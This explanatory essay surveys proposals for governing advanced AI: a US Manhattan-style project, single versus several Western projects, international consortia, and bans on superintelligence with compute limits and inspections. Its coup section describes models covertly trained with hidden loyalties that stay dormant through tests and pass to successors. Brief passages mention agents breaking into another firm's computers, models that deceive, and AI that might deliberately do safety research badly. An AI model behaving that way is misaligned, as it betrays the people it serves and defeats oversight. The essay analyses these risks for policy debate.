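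In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, put the idea to Congress. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defines as AI at least as good as people at every kind of thinking. All 12 members voted for the report. The commission asked for long-term contracts with AI and data-centre companies, and for a military priority rating that makes suppliers fill the programme's orders before almost any others. Both measures would speed up the work, but the recommendation included no safety standard for the AI.

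By December 2026 Congress had not created the programme. Private investors have supplied money on a similar scale through OpenAI's Stargate data-centre venture, which President Trump announced at the White House in January 2025. The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak. That share would be about $100 billion a year today, roughly what Stargate plans to spend each year, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project in his order. It gives scientists AI tools through the national laboratories but doesn't merge the AI companies or put the government in charge of their models.

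Aschenbrenner's forecast could still come true by 2028. But the attack on Hugging Face was close to the kind of demonstration he had in mind, and the White House responded to the alarm that followed with a voluntary accord.

### Why safety is a reason to merge

Suppose three American companies are spaced a month apart, and the nearest Chinese developer is six months behind the leader. If the leading company stops for three months to examine a worrying test result, both American rivals will pass it. A merged project could stop for the same three months and still be ahead. In the mathematical race model described earlier, the leader also takes more precautions when its lead is larger.

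Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. He imagines the project's leaders wondering whether ambiguous safety measurements justify delaying the next training run by three months, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He isn't confident that officials would decide well, but he thinks private companies would be even worse placed, because commercial pressure could push them all to rush ahead.

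A lead makes waiting possible, but the people in charge must also want to wait. If Congress funds a project to beat China, the project's director will find it hard to justify leaving the computers idle. The director would also be judging the project's own work, because under the Commission's plan no outside body would decide whether the AI was safe, and secrecy would prevent most independent scientists from checking. A single project can therefore be part of a friendliness-first regime only if a law or treaty requires it to pass a test.

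### One Western project or several?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the most careful comparison of one Western project with several. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines how merging the projects would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

A single government-led project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also improves safety in some ways. Companies examine each other's systems for faults, publish safety research to look responsible, and sell safer products to customers who can tell the difference.

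A single project could lengthen or shorten the West's lead over China. Pooling all the West's chips should speed up the work, but bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could slow it down. China might respond with a merged project of its own. It might also try to delay the Americans, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

It is just as uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also be a more attractive target, so spies would attack it earlier and harder, and a very large project has more staff to bribe and more buildings to break into. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would probably do more to keep the model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying.

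They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. Without competition, it would also have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It could work more closely with the White House than any one of several companies could, because those companies would have to share access to one president. Its founders could require it to license its models to many firms, or forbid it to lobby politicians and buy media companies. But a project that became powerful enough could ignore these rules, whereas a company can't get rid of its competitors just by deciding to.

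Hadshar and Davidson conclude that nobody should be confident that merging AI projects into one would be good, and they tentatively guess that it would be bad on balance. This depends partly on the risk that people lose control of AI, which Hadshar and Davidson put below 10 per cent. Many people who disagree about a single project do so because they disagree about that risk. Suppose, for illustration, that dictatorship and losing control are equally bad, and that a merger adds 5 percentage points to the risk of dictatorship and cuts the risk of losing control by a fifth. If the risk of losing control is 10 per cent, the merger removes 2 points of it and does more harm than good, but if the risk is 50 per cent, the merger removes 10 points and is worth having.

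Some supporters say a merger will happen anyway because each new model is so expensive. Hadshar and Davidson reply that high costs reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs $100 billion and brings in $300 billion, two developers could split the income and both make a profit. Governments can also keep the leader from getting too far ahead, for example by making it sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the computing power used for its best one.

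The two researchers care less about the number of projects than about how well each is run. A central project might train the basic models and test their safety, then leave private companies to adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several companies might continue separately but need a central body's approval before training much more capable models. The second arrangement would give the public most of the control over safety expected from a merger, without giving one organization control of all the AI.

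### How AI could help a small group seize power

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev. Elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how AI could let plotters succeed without human cooperation.

1. *AI takes over the work.* Armed forces buy autonomous weapons, and ministries use AI for planning, surveillance and administration. Each purchase may be sensible by itself, but the number of people whose refusal would matter falls.
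2. *The AI is loyal to a few people.* A head of state might openly insist that military AI obey the chain of command, with himself at the top. Alternatively, someone at the developer might secretly train a model to serve them. A hidden loyalty could stay inactive through every test, and it could spread if the model helps to train its successors.
3. *The same people have exclusive access to the best AI.* They can use it to plan, break into computers, design weapons and look for legal excuses, while opponents have only weaker systems to help them notice and respond.
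4. *They act.* They might order the machines to take the capital, or dismantle elections and courts more gradually. By then few humans are in a position to disobey.

A chief executive, a general or an elected president could follow this route. A president starts with legal command of an army, while a chief executive knows more about the AI. A government-led project would put both advantages in one organisation, which weakens Aschenbrenner's argument that existing institutions can be trusted with superintelligence. Those institutions have worked partly because presidents needed the consent of the people who carried out their orders.

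Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several safeguards. Developers and governments would agree that AI must refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, and would publish the rules their models follow. No leader could have a private version without those rules. Outside experts would search models for hidden loyalties, and developers would protect the training process against their own senior staff as well as spies. Armed forces would buy AI from several suppliers so that one corrupted model could not control everything. Legislatures, courts and other bodies that oversee the government would get AI as capable as the government's.

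These precautions are sensible even if a coup is unlikely, but several of them need more than one developer. With a single project, the army has one supplier, and most of the people skilled enough to find a hidden loyalty work for the organisation under suspicion. The first safeguard is also difficult because an AI that refuses unlawful orders must reliably tell them from lawful ones, and both sides in an attempted coup usually claim the law is with them.

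No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so no one can say how likely one is. The argument is strongest on the first step, which requires neither superintelligence nor a conspiracy. Governments can already decide which military and police jobs must stay with people who can refuse orders.

### The danger of racing another state

China would see a US project strong enough to protect against it as a threat. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions that motivate a race: that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions make racing disastrous.

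If superintelligence could destroy a country's nuclear deterrent, a nuclear power might attack the data centres of a rival that was close to building it. The United States could avoid a Chinese attack only if China didn't understand the danger, didn't know how far the American project had got, or thought it could still win. If China didn't understand the danger, there would be no race to win. Secrecy is unlikely because huge data centres are visible from space. And if China thought it could win, the race would be close, so the United States would not have the long lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

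An advantage that large also implies very rapid progress, since other countries would keep up if progress were gradual. Rapid progress leaves little time to find out whether the AI is under control. Even if it is under control, the few people who command it could dominate their own country as easily as a foreign one. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the project could well end the liberal democracy it was meant to defend.

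They deny that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. They think it is a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Applied to the United States and China, their illustrative pay-offs are:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
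| **United States races** | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability that China holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. On these figures, the two sides need very little trust, and inspections could miss a lot without ruining the agreement.

The threshold is low because a country that holds back alone gets 0, only slightly worse than the 1 for an open race. But if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, a country that holds back alone is at its rival's mercy. With −100 in place of the 0, the United States should hold back only if *p* is above about 93 per cent. The assumption that makes racing so dangerous therefore also makes mistaken trust much more dangerous, so the inspections would have to be very good.

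Katzke and Futerman expect that inspectors could monitor a superintelligence project well, because it would need the largest data centres and would look different from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024, because companies now try to reach superintelligence by improving the same general models they sell, in data centres that also serve ordinary customers. Inspectors could still count the chips, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for.

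The strongest reply to *The Manhattan Trap* is that a rival may build superintelligence anyway, and Katzke and Futerman give an example themselves. Suppose the United States is about to finish building superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which the United States regards as equivalent to its own destruction. Stopping is then twice as risky as continuing, so the United States continues.

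That decision could be rational for the United States and terrible for everyone else. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the Americans stop, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds superintelligence, so the chance of a global catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is 2 per cent. If they continue, it is 10 per cent. Someone in Brazil or Kenya who fears extinction more than Chinese dominance would want them to stop. In this example, a treaty would change the American decision only if it brought the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 per cent.

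### Is China racing?

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun. They see nothing comparable to the extreme secrecy and strict technology controls that both sides imposed in the nuclear arms race. They also don't see China's leaders talking or acting, at least in public, as if they meant to reach superintelligence first. They suggest that American technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation and public support, have encouraged the belief in a race. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a government could hide a superintelligence programme. But if China is not racing, a project led by the American government could persuade it to start.

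Their three risks are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that both countries lose control of the AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that the race would lead to war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack, and a strike on a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely reckless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to stop a shift in power, and tension over Taiwan already gives the two countries something to fight about.

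Rendall and colleagues also examine Aschenbrenner's plan for the United States to use a lead over China to work on safety. The plan requires China to do nothing to stop the Americans before they finish, and then either to accept American terms or to be disarmed with tolerable losses. It also requires an American government that cares about safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

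Their most practical suggestion is to share safety methods with rivals. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Likewise, no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Sharing requires no treaty or inspectors, and it would help even if China built superintelligence anyway. It can't help much if nobody has found a reliable method to share, or if a government in a hurry decides not to use it.

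### Votes for several countries

A project run by an alliance of countries might be harder for one leader to capture than a national one. The philosopher William MacAskill sketched such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as work in progress. The project is meant to give a group of democracies a temporary monopoly on AGI, so that they can slow development when necessary, and to keep any one country from controlling superintelligence alone.

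MacAskill argues for including several countries because any one democracy has a reasonable chance of turning authoritarian, while several are unlikely all to do so, according to the summary in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. If each of five members had an independent 10 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, the chance that all five would do so would be 1 in 100,000. The real figure would be much higher, because democracies tend to decline in waves and for common reasons.

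MacAskill takes as his model Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on their investment. The American share was about 61 per cent at first, enough to block any decision, but important decisions also needed the support of partners holding a further 12.5 per cent. MacAskill would likewise tie votes to ownership, and would begin with a small group of democracies, first among them the Five Eyes intelligence partners: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

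The other members would have a say in relatively few decisions, and Forethought expects the United States to run the project from day to day. This makes the plan easier for Washington to accept but limits the protection it offers. If the United States held 55 per cent of the votes, for example, it could approve the launch of a superintelligence alone under a simple majority rule. Under a two-thirds rule, it would need the support of partners with about another 12 per cent of the votes. Even then, an American president who no longer cared about the treaty could send troops to the data centres, unless some of the centres were in other countries or the partners held keys needed to run the AI.

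The voting shares could matter for a very long time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI becomes the world's effective government without anyone planning it. In that case Bostrom's singleton would start as a company or a defence programme, with a constitution its founders had written for another purpose. The Five Eyes contain about 6 per cent of humanity. Any scheme that tied votes to investment would give the poorest countries almost no influence over a body that might govern them.

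### OpenAI's attempt to keep control dispersed

The founders of OpenAI worried about the same concentration of power and tried to prevent it without a government. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that AI was probably impossible to stop, and that someone other than Google should build it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. They and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit that December. Two years later Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, reminded Musk that OpenAI aimed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship" and objected to terms that might have let Musk become the dictator. Musk left the board in 2018.

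In 2018 OpenAI adopted a charter promising not to help anyone concentrate power unduly. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any careful project with similar values that came close to AGI first. This was a voluntary route to a single project, although OpenAI would judge whether a rival qualified.

OpenAI needed more money, so in 2019 it created a company that could pay investors up to a fixed limit (100 times their investment for the earliest ones), and Microsoft put in $1 billion. The non-profit's board kept full legal control, and in November 2023 it used that control to dismiss Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

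Aschenbrenner evidently means this episode when he writes that special governance structures at AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". The episode supports his view that a private board is a weak restraint. It also supports the analysis of coups, because the staff won by threatening to refuse to work. If AI did most of OpenAI's research, whoever controlled the AI could ignore such a threat, whether the staff were defending a chief executive or trying to stop one.

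In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. It also removed the limits on profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation can still appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. But almost the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors were largely supervising themselves.

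The attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI change its structure in return for commitments on safety and control. This gave them some power over the company's structure, but voters in other states and countries had no say in the agreement. Thirteen months later, Bonta brought his lawsuit. That same month, Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on superintelligence, which no single company could impose on the others.

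OpenAI's founders hoped that no one group would control advanced AI. No one group does today, but their governance structure did little to bring this about. Several of OpenAI's leading figures left and started competitors: Amodei and other former employees founded Anthropic in 2021, Musk founded xAI in 2023, and Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Their departures spread power among more companies and increased the number competing to build advanced AI.

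## Banning superintelligence until it is shown to be safe

A ban on superintelligence would stop every company in the race at once, so no company would fall behind by being careful. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published a short statement demanding one. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls on governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

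More than 71,000 people have signed the call for a ban. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, once President Trump's chief strategist, as signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counts five Nobel laureates among them. Such different people could agree partly because the demand leaves out details they might have argued about, such as limits, inspectors and penalties.

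The Statement is the best-known modern demand that superhuman AI be shown to be safe before it is built. It sets a lower standard than the Singularity Institute once did, because scientists can agree that something is safe without a mathematical proof.

### Who would certify the two conditions?

Scientists are far from a consensus on safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences. In it, 38 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

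A consensus is harder to define. Suppose that 95 members of a panel of 100 scientists put the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and the other five put it at 1 in 2. Most people would call that a consensus, yet the panel's average estimate is about 2.6 per cent, or 26 times the majority's estimate. The condition therefore needs to specify a maximum risk as well as a level of agreement, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give the dissenters.

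Somebody also has to choose the panel. Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for companies that would profit from lifting the ban, while many safety researchers entered the field because they were already worried. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is one model, in which scientists write the assessment and governments approve its summary line by line. But climate scientists can measure the climate, whereas under a ban the panel would have no superintelligence to examine and would have to judge its safety from weaker systems.

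Public support raises similar problems. A government might cite an opinion poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament as evidence of it, and these could give different answers. "Strong" might mean 51 per cent or 75 per cent. The signatories also don't specify which public they mean, and Americans are only about 4 per cent of humanity.

A clear advantage of requiring both conditions is that it would stop experts from imposing the risk on an unwilling public, or an enthusiastic public from overruling experts who thought the machine would kill people.

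### What polls show

FLI surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Five per cent supported the status quo, which FLI described as fast, unregulated development. Mowshowitz quoted both figures in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

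With 2,000 respondents, random sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, so the wording of the question matters more. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI after a proof with people who would never accept it, and the two groups would disagree once there was a proof. Few people would choose to build a machine before it is safe when asked only about safety. The answer might change if respondents were also told that waiting could delay cures or let China go first. "Fast, unregulated development" is also an unattractive name for the alternative.

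Two surveys from April 2023 suggest how much wording can affect support for a pause in AI development. The polling company YouGov asked Americans about pausing some AI development, using several wordings, and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour and 19 to 23 per cent against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked about 2,400 adults a similar question and estimated that 51 per cent were in favour, 25 per cent against and 20 per cent neutral. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the difference. Supporters led by roughly 40 points in YouGov's results and by 26 in Rethink Priorities' survey, where they still outnumbered opponents by two to one.

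Support doesn't necessarily disappear when a question mentions a drawback, either. In spring 2025 Gallup asked more than 3,000 Americans to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing it as quickly as possible with fewer rules. They preferred the rules by 80 per cent to 9. But a person can want rules without wanting a ban, and none of these surveys measured whether people would accept inspections, a treaty with China or decades of waiting. All of them also predate the attack on Hugging Face. The surveys are good evidence that Americans dislike the present policy, but much weaker evidence that they would support any particular ban.

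### MIRI's draft treaty

A draft by Scher and his colleagues at MIRI shows what governments would have to do to carry out the Statement. They argue that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They want a halt that might last for decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years, so the agreement has to cover the world.

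*Limits on training.* The draft restricts the total number of arithmetic operations developers can use to train a model. The right-hand column below gives the time 16 Nvidia H100 chips would need, assuming each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and achieves half of that in practice.

| Operations used in training | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | No approval needed | Up to 2 weeks |
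| 10^22 to 10^24 | Coalition must approve and monitor | 2 weeks to 4 years |
| Above 10^24 | Forbidden | More than 4 years |

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone has been able to download since January 2025. People could keep using such models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, and they think setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

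Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Governments would track new chips from the factory and look for existing ones through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary registration because each superpower would assume that the other was hiding chips.

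Inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips. They would mainly check whether a chip was running an existing model, which the draft allows, or training a new one. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant devices that could make this check on the chip, so that owners would face fewer visits.

*Limits on research.* Better algorithms make AI more capable on the same chips, so the draft also forbids research that would lead towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. It allows specialised AI, such as the software in self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that developers of medium-sized models used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest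 secret research.

States that stayed out of the coalition would lose access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. If one of them tried to build superintelligence, the coalition would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. It could then use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the project, a phrase that could cover sabotage or military force.

The draft is useful mainly because it shows how many institutions and rules a one-sentence demand requires. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for all this does not exist, and propose starting with modest measures to build confidence and transparency. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

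### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence nationally on 23 September 2026. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release Sanders's office had issued three weeks earlier, they pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each promised to pause or stop if their AI advanced beyond their ability to keep it safe. They said that none had taken meaningful steps to honour the promise, and that the bill would hold the companies to it.

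The bill forbids two kinds of AI system. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the first exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included AI that only matched human performance or could easily be modified to match it.

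If AI systems are compared with an average adult, a court might decide that some current models already qualify, because they do better than most people at many kinds of written work. Far fewer systems would qualify if the comparison were with the best expert in each field. The part about disempowering humanity is closer to the danger that worries supporters, but no company could safely test it in full.

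The bill also bans AI with any of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which it defines as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. They include an AI's capacity to automate AI research, hack into computers by getting round restrictions, help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people, and modify its own functions. This is meant to stop developers before they reach superintelligence, because a ban after that would come too late.

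A separate pause would begin at once for systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, ten times MIRI's limit. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a system to the public. Individuals who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the business.

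The pause would end when officials were ready, whether or not AI was safe. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, which would extend the pause indefinitely, while one who disliked the pause could quickly appoint people who favoured the industry and have them write weak rules. The officials' rules would also set the standard for approval, so Congress would be voting for a safety test without knowing how hard it would be to pass.

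The Sanders and Casar bill sets up a friendliness-first regime for advanced AI but has no such test for superintelligence, which it would ban permanently. Even a developer with a perfect proof of friendliness would have to persuade Congress to change the law. The Statement would lift its ban once scientists and the public were satisfied.

Some employees of AI companies support the proposed ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not play such games. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors but wanted a "more measured approach". In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist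 and long-standing critic of the AI industry, opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral, though he accepts that the country may need a pause, perhaps for years, and wants an AI agency.

The bill would direct the government to seek agreements with other countries against superintelligence, but the American pause would start without them. The United States would then lose its lead in about six months, going by MIRI's estimate of how far China is behind. Supporters can answer that someone has to stop first, and that a country calling for a treaty is more convincing if it has already accepted the limits itself. That is a reasonable case for a short pause during negotiations, but it doesn't justify continuing the pause alone if they fail, unless American companies are so much more dangerous than Chinese ones that stopping them is worthwhile anyway.

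Cappelletti gave the bill "long odds" in a Congress with a Republican majority. It had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027. ControlAI, a British campaign group, says it is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### Would the bill outlaw today's AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that the bill would outlaw current models if its sponsors are right about what those models can do. When they introduced the bill, the sponsors said that current models can hack into computers by getting round restrictions and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursor traits, and the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of those traits.

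Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he looks forward to medical breakthroughs. A supporter might add that the bill ought to stop the leading models, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so a company might keep a model after making it safer.

That argument supports a strict rule for the leading laboratories, but not one this broad. A student who downloaded a model that sometimes deceives people would possess a forbidden system. The phrase "could lead to" broadens the rule further, because almost any improvement in AI could eventually lead to superintelligence. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, so an engineer might face prison for an ability that nobody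 planned. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids.

Better drafting could fix most of this. Congress could exempt people who merely use a model, and replace each vague trait with a test with a pass mark. The test for hacking, for example, might measure how often a model breaks into a set of well-defended computers without help. The department could update the tests as models changed, but it would then be deciding in practice what the ban covered.

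Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thinks some Republicans might support. Recursive self-improvement is a narrower target but still hard to define, because AI already writes much of the software at the leading companies, including software for building the next model. A law would have to specify how much of that work people must do themselves, and inspectors would have to check compliance inside the companies.

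The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, relies more on testing. It would require independent safety tests before anyone used or released systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build biological or chemical weapons, or evade human control, and it would ban only the most dangerous systems outright. This approach doesn't require an agreed definition of superintelligence, but its tests must be ones that a clever system can't recognise.

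### Better algorithms and weaker limits

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22, and would need no approval under MIRI's lower threshold. Training that model on the 16 chips that anyone may keep at home would take four years if it started now, five months if it started in two years, and 18 days if it started in four.

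The 10^25 limit in the Sanders bill would weaken in the same way, and the department could lower it only so far. If algorithms kept improving long enough, ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. They want to restrict research mainly for this reason, since a government that stops algorithmic progress can leave home computers alone.

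The restriction may not work well enough. An algorithm can be a page of mathematics that a researcher works out in private and emails abroad. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress, and another such invention could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would fail if someone discovered an entirely different kind of AI that needs few chips.

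They thought in November 2025 that their measures would be enough if governments adopted them at once. They also wrote that if an AI could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI may have reached that point. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If AI has reached that point, the draft would now have to include the more intrusive controls that they had hoped to avoid.

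### Cheating and surveillance

A state might sign the treaty and build superintelligence in secret. On the same assumptions about chips as before, breaking MIRI's limit would be easy, since about 130 H100s could do 10^24 operations in six months. They would fit in an ordinary building and nobody would spot them from space. But the state would gain little, because the leading companies already train with far more computation. A secret project that used 10^26 operations in six months would need almost 13,000 chips, worth roughly $400 million at 2025 prices, and nearly 20 megawatts of electricity. A government could afford this, but it would have to hide the purchases, the power supply and the staff throughout.

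If algorithms stop improving, a secret site is more likely to be found the longer it runs. For example, if inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a site in any one year, they will find about two-thirds of such sites within three years. But if algorithms keep improving at their past rate, the same project will need only about 1,400 chips after two years, and the chance of finding it will fall.

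An open violation would be harder to deal with. MIRI's draft lets states keep their chips so that people can go on using AI, which means a state that withdrew could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might give the rest of the world a decade or more to respond, but it would also take away the AI that people already use. Scher and colleagues chose to rely on enforcement instead. That may be enough against a small country, but the coalition could hardly bomb a data centre in China or the United States, so each would comply mainly because it expected the other to resume training if it didn't.

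People who object to surveillance have good reason to ask where it would stop. The draft would have governments track chips, watch training and question scientists about their work. This would cover a few thousand sites and perhaps tens of thousands of people, which is far less surveillance than Bostrom's plan for cameras around everyone's neck. But governments often find new uses for such powers, and a government that wanted to silence a critical researcher could accuse her of forbidden research.

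Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to tyranny, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. The reply is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it, but weaker if superintelligence is far away, because people would then live under the surveillance for decades before it was needed.

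### The comparison with nuclear inspection

Supporters of a ban often point to nuclear inspections. For more than half a century, the International Atomic Energy Agency has checked that states don't divert uranium or plutonium from power stations to bombs. The comparison works best for the supply of materials. Enriching uranium takes large and unusual plants, and making advanced AI chips takes machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build. In both cases inspectors can start from a small number of places and track what they produce.

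Inspectors would have to look for very different things in AI than in nuclear weapons. Uranium for a bomb differs physically from uranium for a power station, and dust from a plant's walls can reveal what it has been making. A chip that trains a forbidden model is identical to one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors have to know what it is computing. A state that steals a perfect bomb design still needs several kilograms of plutonium, whereas a better algorithm reduces the number of chips that a cheat has to hide. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone who has the file can copy it.

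The nuclear system has also survived failures that a ban on superintelligence might not. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and the world has so far avoided nuclear war because those countries have been afraid to use them. If MIRI is right, the first superintelligence could kill everyone whatever its makers intended, so deterrence would not make up for even one breach of the ban.

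The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five states keep their bombs, while MIRI asks the two leading AI powers to stop first. A closer precedent is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. It worked for decades between rivals. But each side had other missiles to protect it, and neither was giving up one of the most profitable technologies in the world.

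### How would the ban end?

Opponents fear that a temporary ban would become permanent, and officials' incentives give some grounds for that fear. Officials may be blamed for a catastrophe if they lift the ban too early, but hardly anyone will blame them for keeping it too long, because patients won't know whether lifting it sooner would have saved them. Bostrom's calculations on the timing of superintelligence show how large the loss from delay could be for people alive now.

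MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause would reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would also use the time to deal with unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power. They reject waiting until AI is closer to superintelligence before pausing, because developers can't reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also don't want to shorten the pause by having AI do the safety research, because early systems might not be good enough at it and more capable ones might deliberately do it badly.

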